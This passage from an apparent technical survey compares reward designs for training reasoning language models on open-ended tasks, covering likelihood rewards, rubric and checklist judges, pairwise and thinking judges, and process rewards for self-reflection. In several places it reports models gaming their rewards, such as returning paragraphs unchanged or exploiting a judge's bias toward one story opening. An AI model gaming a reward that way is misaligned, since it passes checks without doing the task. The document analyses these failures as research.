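$$\hat r=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})-r',\;0,\;1\right)$$

Suppose the tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product of the probabilities is five times as large after the second trace, but their average only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. Using the average as the reward therefore keeps a single unexpected word, such as a synonym, from deciding it.

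The baseline is the same for every trace in a group, so without clipping it would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. It matters only because clipping gives zero reward to any trace that makes the answer less likely than no trace would. Removing this step still lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 52.7. Replacing the average with the product lowered it to 33.5.

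RLPR's published tests cover questions with definite answers. Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, and the model averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks. The averages were 52.6 for training with a rule-based checker, 52.0 for a model trained with a verifier and 49.4 for VeriFree. RLPR probably did better than the rule-based checker because the checker rejected correct answers in unfamiliar phrasing. For the same reason, on a sample of responses to general questions that people had labelled, the checker scored only 0.61 for ranking correct responses above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance.

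NOVER ranks the traces instead of using their scores directly. It first computes the perplexity of the reference answer, with an adjustment for the length of the trace:

$$P=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_t\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})}{|y^*|\,N(|z|)}\right),\qquad N(|z|)=\max(1,\,1+\log|z|)$$

Among $n$ valid outputs, the one with the $k$-th lowest value gets a reward of $(n-k+1)/n$, so four traces for the library thread would get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For questions with one right answer, only the best trace gets a reward. Ranking works for answers of any length, but it spreads the rewards just as widely when the differences between traces are only noise.

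As written, the length adjustment lowers the value for longer traces even if they add nothing. If the answer's ordinary perplexity is 8, a 100-token trace gets 1.45 and a 400-token trace gets 1.35. A second reward favors shorter traces by giving each output credit for every rival that has both a longer trace and a higher value. In trials without this second reward, traces either grew into long, garbled text or shrank to a few keywords. *NOVER* attributes this to a growing mismatch between the model being trained and the copy that does the scoring, and updates the copy regularly to limit the mismatch. The length adjustment may also have encouraged the long traces.

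On WebInstruct, a set of general questions with reference answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.6% after NOVER and 33.5% after SFT. The gap was larger on a long-form task, writing short stories that explain social situations to autistic children, where NOVER reached 50.8% and SFT 37.9%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.7% on the stories, so NOVER was still well short of ordinary instruction training. NOVER also scored lower than SFT, 23.4% to 29.7%, on a test that includes questions with false premises, which the model should decline to answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces, and the base model rarely declined.

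### Weighting the tokens that depend on the reasoning

Averaging keeps the reward from vanishing, but it can obscure a trace's effect on a small part of the answer. If a good trace, A, raises the probability of 5 of 200 tokens from 0.3 to 0.8 and leaves the rest alone, the average rises by only $5\times0.5/200=0.0125$. GRPO would magnify that difference, along with any noise. Suppose trace B leaves those five tokens at 0.3 but suits the tone of the reference, which makes each of the other 195 tokens 0.02 more likely. The average then rises by 0.0195, so B gets a higher reward than A.

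*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this kind. The task was to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper after reviewers had commented on it. In one trace, the model inferred that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph to match. In another, it gave up. The plain average was higher for the second trace, because the first had made a single token, the number 2, less likely. Only three tokens in the reference had probabilities that changed much from one trace to another. Across the paper's datasets, such tokens typically made up 2–3% of the reference, and in legal contracts often less than 1%.

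Their reward, R3, gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between traces. For trace $i$,

$$r_i=\sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\text{clip}\big(\pi(y^*_j\mid x,z_i,y^*_{<j}),\,\lambda_{\text{low}},\,\lambda_{\text{high}}\big),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of token $j$'s probability across the group and $\omega$ sets how sharply the weights differ. The clipping flattens tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible after every trace. In the example, with only A and B in the group, $\sigma$ is 0.25 for the five tokens and 0.01 for the others. With $\omega=2$, each of the five counts about 1.6 times as much as any other token. A's gain becomes 0.0199 and B's 0.0192, so A now wins, though narrowly. Xu and colleagues use values of $\omega$ between 1 and 2, so the correction is a mild one. Values above 4 put too much weight on a handful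 of tokens and magnified the noise.

R3 has the same weakness as the other likelihood rewards. It scores the trace by the reference answer and does not take into account the response the model wrote. In the revision task, the model sometimes learned to return the paragraph unchanged and still earned high rewards. Direct Reasoning Optimization therefore adds rubric gates. For each request, a language model writes a few yes-or-no criteria that the reference meets, such as whether the library thread gives the opening hours. Training skips a group if no response meets one of the criteria, or if any of the top-scoring quarter meets fewer than 60% of them. The criteria are used only to select groups for training, unlike in methods that use a rubric as the whole reward. When the researchers added rubric scores to R3 instead, the results were worse and the model again returned paragraphs unchanged.

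A final filter keeps only requests where the probabilities vary enough for the model to learn from them, which is between 12% and 18% of each of the three largest datasets. The table shows the effect of each part. The first two columns give the win rate against the untrained model on long-form tasks. Contract review combines a written answer with a checkable label, and the financial questions have short numerical answers.

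| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical answers | Contract review (F1) | Financial questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| R3 with gates and filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

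All the rewards did about equally well on the short financial answers, as the dilution argument predicts. The gates, which do inspect the response, helped about as much as the token weights on the two long-form tasks. The original paper's table labels the log-probability row "VeriFree", but VeriFree rewards the probability of the whole answer and used only very short answers, so this row is not a fair test of it.

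These rewards can't be used to train a matched direct model, because it has no trace to reward. The closest equivalent is SFT on the same reference answers, and Direct Reasoning Optimization beat it on both long-form tasks. SFT even made performance on paragraph revision worse. This is more encouraging than the result from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, but the two experiments had different measures and starting points. Xu and colleagues compared response quality, and their Qwen3 models could already reason before the training.

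### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

The best evidence that a likelihood reward can improve creative writing comes from Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. Their model receives a sketch of a whole novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan $a$. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the author's real next chapter $y^*$ with and without the plan:

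$$I=100\times\left(1-\frac{\text{PPL}(y^*\mid x,a)}{\text{PPL}(y^*\mid x)}\right)$$

The reward is 0 if a plan improves the chapter's perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for an improvement from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. For example, a plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5% and gets a reward of 0.9. The thresholds are low because plans make little difference at first. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's plans made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average.

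The data came from 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that they were in the models' pretraining data. Twenty-two of the books supplied 1,004 chapters for training. When people compared new chapters in pairs, they preferred those written from the trained model's plans, on almost every criterion, to those from untrained models and from a model fine-tuned on the real chapters. The preference was strongest for science fiction and fantasy.

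This design isolates the effect of the trace unusually well. The frozen model also writes the new chapters, so any improvement over the chapters it writes without a plan must come from the plan. In most other experiments, training changes both the plan and the way the model writes from it.

Much of the text in such reasoning may be unnecessary. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) let a model replace some of its written steps with internal vectors. On chapter prediction and plot-hole detection, the model kept 69–96% of the gain from reinforcement learning with traces that were 77–92% shorter.

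### One reference for many good responses

All these methods assume that a trace which makes one good answer more likely is a good trace in general. This is reasonable for factual questions, where good answers differ mainly in wording. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding other correct forms of each answer to a set of mathematics problems, and scores improved only slightly.

Open-ended requests are harder because a plan has to choose between good options. Suppose half of all good library threads open with a child's first library card and half with a joke about overdue books. Without a plan, a model might give each opening a probability of 0.5. After a trace that chooses the library card, it might give that opening 0.9 and the joke 0.1. If the references contain both openings equally often, their average log-probability falls from −0.69 to −1.20, because the trace lowers the joke's log-probability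 more than it raises the library card's. A log-probability reward therefore discourages the model from committing to one option in the trace, which may be one reason the traces in the Alpaca experiment vanished.

With plain probabilities, as in RLPR, the average stays at 0.5, so the choice makes no difference. But if 60% of the references open with the child, a trace that always chooses the child raises the average from 0.52 to 0.58. The reward then favours the most conventional plan, even if the less common opening is just as good.

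A trace written from the request alone can help by working out what the request implies, but it can't contain information about which good answer a particular author wrote. The long-form successes are mostly on tasks where the request implies a lot. In the revision task, the request includes the original paragraph and the reviewers' comments, and in the task of planning a novel's next chapter, it includes a synopsis of that chapter. A request for a short story about a lighthouse contains far less information, and Xu and colleagues say that their method does not suit creative writing without a reference.

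The quality of the reference also matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced the original references with the best of four answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on paragraph revision and from 57.6% to 55.1% on medical answers. Both win rates stayed above 50%, so training with imperfect references still helped, but less.

NOVER avoids the need for a reference story. The model writes a story, which takes the place of the trace, and then an assessment of it. The story is rewarded for making an assessment based on the genre's writing guidelines more likely, so many different stories can score well. This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the social stories from 50.8% to 64.4%, and people who compared 100 examples preferred the new stories on every guideline. It requires guidelines that define a good story, which this genre has but most fiction does not.

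### Rewarding answers that differ from the reference

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, keep the single reference but add a bonus for departing from it. Let $r(y^*)$ be the average token probability of the reference after the trace, as in RLPR, and $r(y)$ the same average for the model's own answer. With $\Delta=\max(r(y^*)-r(y),0)$, the reward is

$$\alpha\,r(y^*)+\beta\,\Delta\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\Delta\le\frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right],\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

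The bonus encourages somewhat less probable wording when the trace makes the reference likely, on the assumption that the model's own answer is then probably right too. The limit on $\Delta$ stops the model from earning the bonus with very unusual answers. But $\Delta$ measures only how unusual an answer is for the model, so it can't distinguish original answers from clumsy ones.

The bonus is also tiny. With the default settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$, it never exceeds a thousandth of $r(y^*)$. If the reference averages 0.60 and the model's answer 0.55, the main term is 0.594 and the bonus 0.0005. The bonus can hardly change how traces rank unless they are almost equally good.

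The reported gains are surprisingly large for such a small term. On Qwen2.5-7B, Huang and colleagues report an average lead over RLPR of about 12 points on logic puzzles and on code, and 3.4 points on WritingBench. Against their own run with the bonus switched off, which is a better comparison, the lead falls to 1.5 points on the English logic puzzles and 5.5 on the one coding test included. The writing lead stays at 3.4 points (70.9 against 67.5), but it shrinks to 0.8 when $\beta$ rises to 0.1.

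With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DARL scored 71.6 on WritingBench and RLPR scored 53.5. The paper reports 66.3 for the untrained model, but this may be a copying error, because five of that model's seven scores, including this one, are identical to those of an unrelated Qwen model in the same table. If the figure is correct, RLPR made the model's writing much worse.

DARL seems to make models more tolerant of other phrasings. Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers, and the model trained with DARL gave the reworded versions a higher probability than the model trained with RLPR did. But the reworded answers kept the same content, whereas a library thread with a different opening would change it. The models were also trained on RLPR's general reasoning questions, which included no creative writing, so WritingBench measured only how well that training carried over to writing.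 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction training and no likelihood reward, scored 80.7 on WritingBench.

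## Rubrics and judge models as the reward

A likelihood reward scores the trace against one reference answer, so a plan that leads to an equally good but different response gets little reward. A rubric allows more variation. Instead of a finished library thread, the trainer supplies a list of things any good thread should do, and a judge checks each response against it.

### Turning criteria into a number

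A rubric for a prompt $x$ consists of $k$ criteria with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$. The judge reads a response $y$ and sets $c_j(x,y)$ to 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose the rubric for the library thread has three criteria: six tweets of fewer than 280 characters each (weight 5), plain language (weight 3) and the opening hours in the last tweet (weight 2). A thread that meets only the first and third criteria scores $(5+2)/10=0.7$. GRPO can use this score like any other reward. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer is correct.

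Such scores are coarse because these three criteria can produce only seven different rewards. A thread that meets only the first criterion gets 0.5, the same as a thread that meets only the other two. A criterion also provides no training signal if every response in a group passes or fails it, because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. Even a long rubric can therefore give the model very little to learn from.

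### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the idea on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The researchers weighted each criterion by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 16 responses per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

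They compared the weighted share with a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did best overall. It beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science exam. The HealthBench result deserves some caution, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing and HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA is cleaner evidence, because its questions have right answers.

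A further experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs used the single rating.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9 |
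| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Much of the benefit comes from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge raises the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric adds another 4.2. The weakest rubric beats the reference-based rating by only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues describe the lead as clear.

There is little evidence that the weights matter. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Including more criteria seems to matter more than weighting them precisely.

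Gunjal and colleagues describe no separate reasoning trace. The policy writes a response, and the judge scores it. Some of their rubrics reward reasoning that the user can see. One medical rubric includes a criterion for showing each step of a dosage calculation. A thinking model that did the calculation in a hidden trace would have to repeat the steps in its response to get credit.

### Checklist rewards

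Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, worked with requests closer to everyday chat. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat and had small models write responses of varying quality to each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. Every checklist also included one general item on whether the response directly answered the request, because some early models had learned to describe a response instead of writing it.

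The training has four steps:

1. Sample two responses to each instruction.
2. Have the 72-billion-parameter model score each response on each item from 0 to 100. Do this 25 times and take the average. Where a program can check the item, average its verdict with the judge's.
3. Combine the item scores into a weighted average, and keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.
4. Train with DPO, treating the higher-scoring response as the chosen one.

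Training therefore uses only the checklist's ranking of responses, not the size of the difference between them. The table compares this method with DPO on preferences from other sources, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. InFoBench and FollowBench test how well models follow requests with several constraints. The IFEval column gives the strict score per prompt, and the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores control for style and length, respectively.

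| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

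The two rows that use the same judge give the most informative comparison. The checklist raises every score by 3.7 to 8 points, so the gain does not come simply from using a large model as the grader. The title overstates the advantage over reward models, because checklists do better on explicit constraints but Skywork does better on both general chat benchmarks.

This study has no reasoning traces either. The starting model answers directly, and the preference pairs contain only responses. Neither study can show whether a rubric helps a model learn to think, or whether thinking helps it satisfy a rubric. The newer rubric studies below have the same limitation, since their main experiments vary the reward, not whether the model writes a trace. They provide evidence about grader quality, which RLMT showed to matter more than the trace.

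### Who writes the criteria, and from what

Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria by whether they come from the task, the behaviour of models, or outside knowledge. The simplest option is to use the same list for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Drawing criteria only from the instruction is also weak, because the checklist tends to repeat the instruction. When Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists that way, the FollowBench score was 72.8, compared with 75.3 when the checklist writer had seen flawed responses.

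Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, argue that the request can be the real obstacle. A request to explain machine learning has so many good answers that its criteria will be either vague or arbitrary. Their method rewrites the request and the rubric together:

1. Four strong models answer the original request, and the method extracts the key points of their answers.
2. A language model builds a narrower scenario in which one or two key points form the core of any correct answer.
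3. Another step compares a strong model's answer with the policy's own answer and writes criteria for what the policy missed.
4. A filter keeps only items on which the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

In one example, the original request asks what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite asks for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses fail all six criteria, so the rubric provides no signal. *QUBRIC*'s rewrite describes a powerlifter with a high morning reading and asks about him as a sports doctor would. Its 13 criteria include ruling out natural causes, and the four responses differ on ten of them.

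Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 of these items. The two right-hand columns are the two parts of Arena-Hard.

| Training | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (starting model) | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Reward model, with length penalty | 79.6 | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| *QUBRIC* without the key points | 78.5 | 73.6 | 57.4 |
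| *QUBRIC* without the filter | 82.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| *QUBRIC* | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Ordinary rubric training left the model slightly worse than it started on all three measures, so using a rubric does not guarantee improvement. *QUBRIC* gained 5.5 points on hard prompts and 7.3 on creative writing but lost a little on IFEval. The filter accounts for much of the gain on hard prompts, which is consistent with the point that a criterion provides a training signal only when responses differ on it.

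*QUBRIC* works by making requests less open-ended, for example by turning a medical question into a case with a definite answer. A request for a poem cannot be changed this way without becoming a different request, so the gain in creative writing must come mostly from skills that carry over from other tasks, and it is not evidence that *QUBRIC* can grade poems.

The wording of the criteria matters too. Zhang and colleagues prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading. A judge given "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" only has to look for that explanation, but a judge given "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" has to work out what is accurate. Agreement between judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.72 on the first type of criterion and 0.61 on the second, although the sample included only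 59 of the second. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, the judges were right 75% to 86% of the time. Some judges erred mostly in one direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 responses and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) draws its criteria from outside knowledge. A model with a search tool collects facts, constraints and common mistakes for a prompt, then turns them into short criteria. The reward is the share of these criteria that the response meets, with each counted equally. The policy, based on Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,000 prompts per round in a format that mixes reasoning with searches. All versions used this format, so again the comparison does not test the effect of reasoning.

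| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Criteria supplied with the training data | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5, after research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini, after research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The policy itself, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

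GPT-5's rubrics beat the existing criteria by half a point or less on the two research benchmarks. They are useful where no such criteria exist, but without a comparison to rubrics GPT-5 wrote for the same prompts without searching, the result does not show that searching helped. The policy's own rubrics worked surprisingly well on GPQA but hardly at all on DeepResearchBench, and a larger model's performance collapsed when the researchers continued the rounds with self-written rubrics for too long.

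The best size for a rubric is also unclear. Mei and colleagues report that scores on research tasks improve steadily as rubrics grow, but their averages, from the smallest rubrics to the largest, are 48.7, 45.4, 49.4 and 50.6. On exam questions, the smallest rubrics did best, at 72.8 compared with 69.0 for the largest. Longer rubrics may suit requests where coverage matters, such as a research report, but these results are too uneven to support a general rule.

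### Scoring one response or comparing two

Both the weighted share and the 1-to-10 rating are pointwise scores, meaning the judge looks at one response at a time. If two library threads satisfy every criterion, they get the same reward even if one is much funnier. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and suggests descriptions of several quality levels as a compromise. Another remedy is to show the judge two responses at once.

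Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, do this with criteria that the judge writes for each pair. The judge first lists the main differences between responses $i$ and $j$. Guided by a fixed set of general principles, it then chooses weighted criteria that bear on those differences. On each criterion $k$ it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (response $i$ is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes

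$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and verdicts of 1, −1 and 2, the score is $(5-3+4)/10=0.6$ in favour of response $i$. In a group of eight, the system picks one response at random as an anchor and compares the other seven with it, which takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The system also adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement that a program can check.

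The researchers trained the same model on the same data with three rewards:

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Pointwise rubric | Pairwise rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese Simple QA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The pairwise rubric has the best average, but most of its lead comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without that benchmark, the pairwise rubric averages 75.6, the reward model 74.6 and the pointwise rubric 74.4, so the pointwise rubric no longer beats the reward model. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, both rubrics did slightly worse than the reward model. The comparison includes no general chat benchmark such as Arena-Hard, so it's unclear how much users would notice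 the differences.

Comparing responses helps the judge predict human preferences. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a grader picks the better response, the pairwise system scores 90.7 and its pointwise version scores 86.1. If the judge writes its criteria before seeing the responses, the score is 86.2. Much of the advantage therefore comes from choosing criteria that fit the actual differences between the responses.

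That flexibility can make scores hard to compare in reinforcement learning. The judge may compare one thread with the anchor on humour and another on clarity, but GRPO treats both scores as measuring the same thing. A fixed rubric is coarser but applies the same standard to every response in the group. Jia and colleagues show that the pairwise reward works in practice, though they tested it with only one policy model.

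### Should the judge itself reason?

A judge model can give its verdict immediately or reason first. In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether reasoning helps in judging creative writing, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, and got opposite results from two kinds of test.

They began by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the better of two Reddit stories, as measured by votes. This model, called Gold, agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They treated its verdicts as the standard from then on and used them to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges with SFT to name the better story, and the thinking judges with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching Gold's verdict after a reasoning trace.

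In the first test, each judge compared pairs from a fixed set of human-written stories and was scored on how often it agreed with Gold. The thinking judges scored highest at every size. GRPO raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter thinking judge from 60.0% to 83.2%.

The second test used the judges to provide the reward. A policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy before it wrote the next pair. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories, and Gold compared them to produce an Elo rating. The answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, the exception being the smallest policy. At the peak, policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points. On the usual scale, this means Gold would pick their stories about 67% of the time. The lead was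 statistically clear in five of the eight settings.

In the static test, the judge reads a fixed set of stories, and every mistake counts the same. In training, the policy writes the stories and keeps changing them towards whatever the judge rewards. Suppose one judge makes mistakes on 20% of pairs, scattered at random, and another on only 15%, but always in favour of stories that open with a storm. The second judge has the better static score, but the policy can learn from it to open every story with a storm, whereas the first judge's mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn.

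Other results also show that a more accurate judge isn't always more useful for training. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Policies trained by thinking judges fell an average of 130 Elo points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the thinking judges may have learned reasoning that fits human stories but becomes unreliable on the policy's stories, though they did not test this.

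The experiment does not establish that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. Gold is also an answer-only model from the same family, so its ratings may share the answer-only judges' biases. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the one from the policy trained with an answer-only judge 42 times, which is close to chance. No people read the stories. Stories also received high ratings despite a lack of variety. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories had the same opening line.

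Still, the result weakens the case for using a thinking judge, which has to write a trace for every verdict. Judge size was a more dependable way to improve the policy, at least for answer-only judges. With a policy of four billion parameters, an answer-only judge of 14 billion gave the best result of all the judge sizes. Raychev and colleagues kept the policies' thinking off throughout, so their study tests reasoning only in the judge. A thinking policy might find a judge's weak points sooner, and the March 2026 study of reasoning judges shows that they have weak points too.

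### Rubrics compared with scalar reward models

A scalar reward model takes a lot of data to train but little compute to use. According to Jia and colleagues, Skywork-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs, but it scores a response in one pass without generating text. A rubric needs no preference data, but someone has to write criteria for every prompt, and the judge has to apply them to every response. Based on Gunjal and colleagues' averages, the judge makes 120 judgments per question if it checks each criterion separately, or 16 if it gives each response a single rating.

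Judge models can require a lot of compute. Viswanathan and colleagues spent 92 hours grading responses on eight GPUs and about three hours training each model. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours, with little loss on IFEval and InFoBench but less reliable gains on FollowBench. Jia and colleagues reserved 128 GPUs for their judge, and scoring still took 45% of each training step. A smaller judge may be enough if the criteria are precise. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy was about as good when they replaced their 235-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one.

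Each kind of reward misses different aspects of a response. Reward models often miss explicit constraints, as the IFEval losses under RLMT also suggest. The difference between reward models and checklists is clearest on FollowBench prompts that restrict the content of the answer, such as by asking for inflation to be considered as well as growth. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met all such constraints 60.0% of the time. Training with the Skywork reward model lowered this to 52.8%, and training with checklists raised it to 66.4%.

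Checklists do badly on safety. They picked the better response 71.4% of the time on the safety part of the original RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. A list of ways to satisfy a request rarely includes a reason to refuse it. *QUBRIC* addresses this by basing 30% of the reward on general criteria, including safety and factual accuracy, that apply to every prompt.

Rubrics also miss qualities that they do not list. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request for a sentence with the word "dense". One response describes a forest so dense that it blocks the sunlight, and the other describes a forest floor covered in dense vegetation. The checklist covers only whether the word appears and whether the sentence is grammatical, and its judge scores the two responses at 97.3 and 96.6. The Skywork reward model scores them at 33.1 and 8.0. The researchers attribute this gap to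 the reward model's oversensitivity to small changes in wording, but it could also reflect a difference in style that the checklist does not cover. One pair of responses is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The difference between a rubric and a reward model affects what the model can learn to do in its reasoning trace. A rubric for the library thread would reward a plan that includes the opening hours, but it would reward a plan that leads to a better first line only if someone had written a criterion for first lines. A reward model might reward the better first line, but it might also reward a longer thread with more exclamation marks.

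## Judging the trace itself

Most of the methods described so far reward a trace only through the response that follows it. This signal is coarse, so some researchers add a process reward, which scores the content of the trace. A process reward can help only if it scores good traces higher than bad ones and the response depends on the trace.

### Traces made from criticised drafts

Liu and colleagues, whose pilot study found almost no checking in traces for writing, set out to teach it. Their method, R2-Write, appeared in April 2026. It starts by producing examples of a model criticising and repairing its own drafts:

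1. A writer model drafts a response to a request.
2. A judge model scores the draft against a rubric and explains what is wrong with it. The rubric combines criteria for this request with general ones, such as fluency and creativity.
3. The writer rewrites the criticism as its own thoughts, noticing a problem and proposing a fix. The prompt encourages phrases such as "Wait, I found that...".
4. The writer revises the draft in line with these thoughts, and the judge scores it again. The pipeline keeps the revision only if the score has gone up.
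5. The cycle repeats until the draft reaches a target score, or for at most three rounds.

In the finished training example, the trace consists of the first thoughts, the first draft and the successful reflections, and the response is the final revision. If the judge objected to a hashtag in the library thread, the trace would contain a remark that the fourth tweet still has a hashtag, and the response would be the thread without it. In one published example, a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary had a light show and a celebrity appearance in the same square at the same time. The trace includes a reflection on the clash and the decision to move the light show to the evening.

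These traces are conversations between two models, rewritten as one model's thoughts. The pipeline discards revisions that fail to raise the score, so a model trained on its examples may learn that revising always improves a draft. This is one reason to check the model's reflections later.

The requests came from REER's DeepWriting-20K and from 10,000 requests for research reports, with search results attached. Liu and colleagues kept the requests where Qwen3-30B-A3B fell furthest behind a reference answer. They used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

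### A reward for each reflection

In the reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1 compares the response with the reference. The response reward $R_a$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge also picks out each reflection in the trace, meaning each passage that names a problem and proposes a fix, and answers three questions about it. Is the problem real? Does the fix suit the rubric? Does the response carry it out? A reflection scores +1 if all three answers are yes and −1 otherwise. The process reward $R_p$ is the average over all reflections, and the total is

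$$R=\begin{cases}0.25\,R_a+0.75\,R_p & \text{if } R_a>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } R_a=0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the trace for the library thread contains three reflections. One removes a hashtag and another shortens the fifth tweet, and both changes appear in the thread. The third decides to move the opening hours to the last tweet, but the response leaves them in the fourth. The process reward is

$$R_p=\frac{1+1-1}{3}=\frac13.$$

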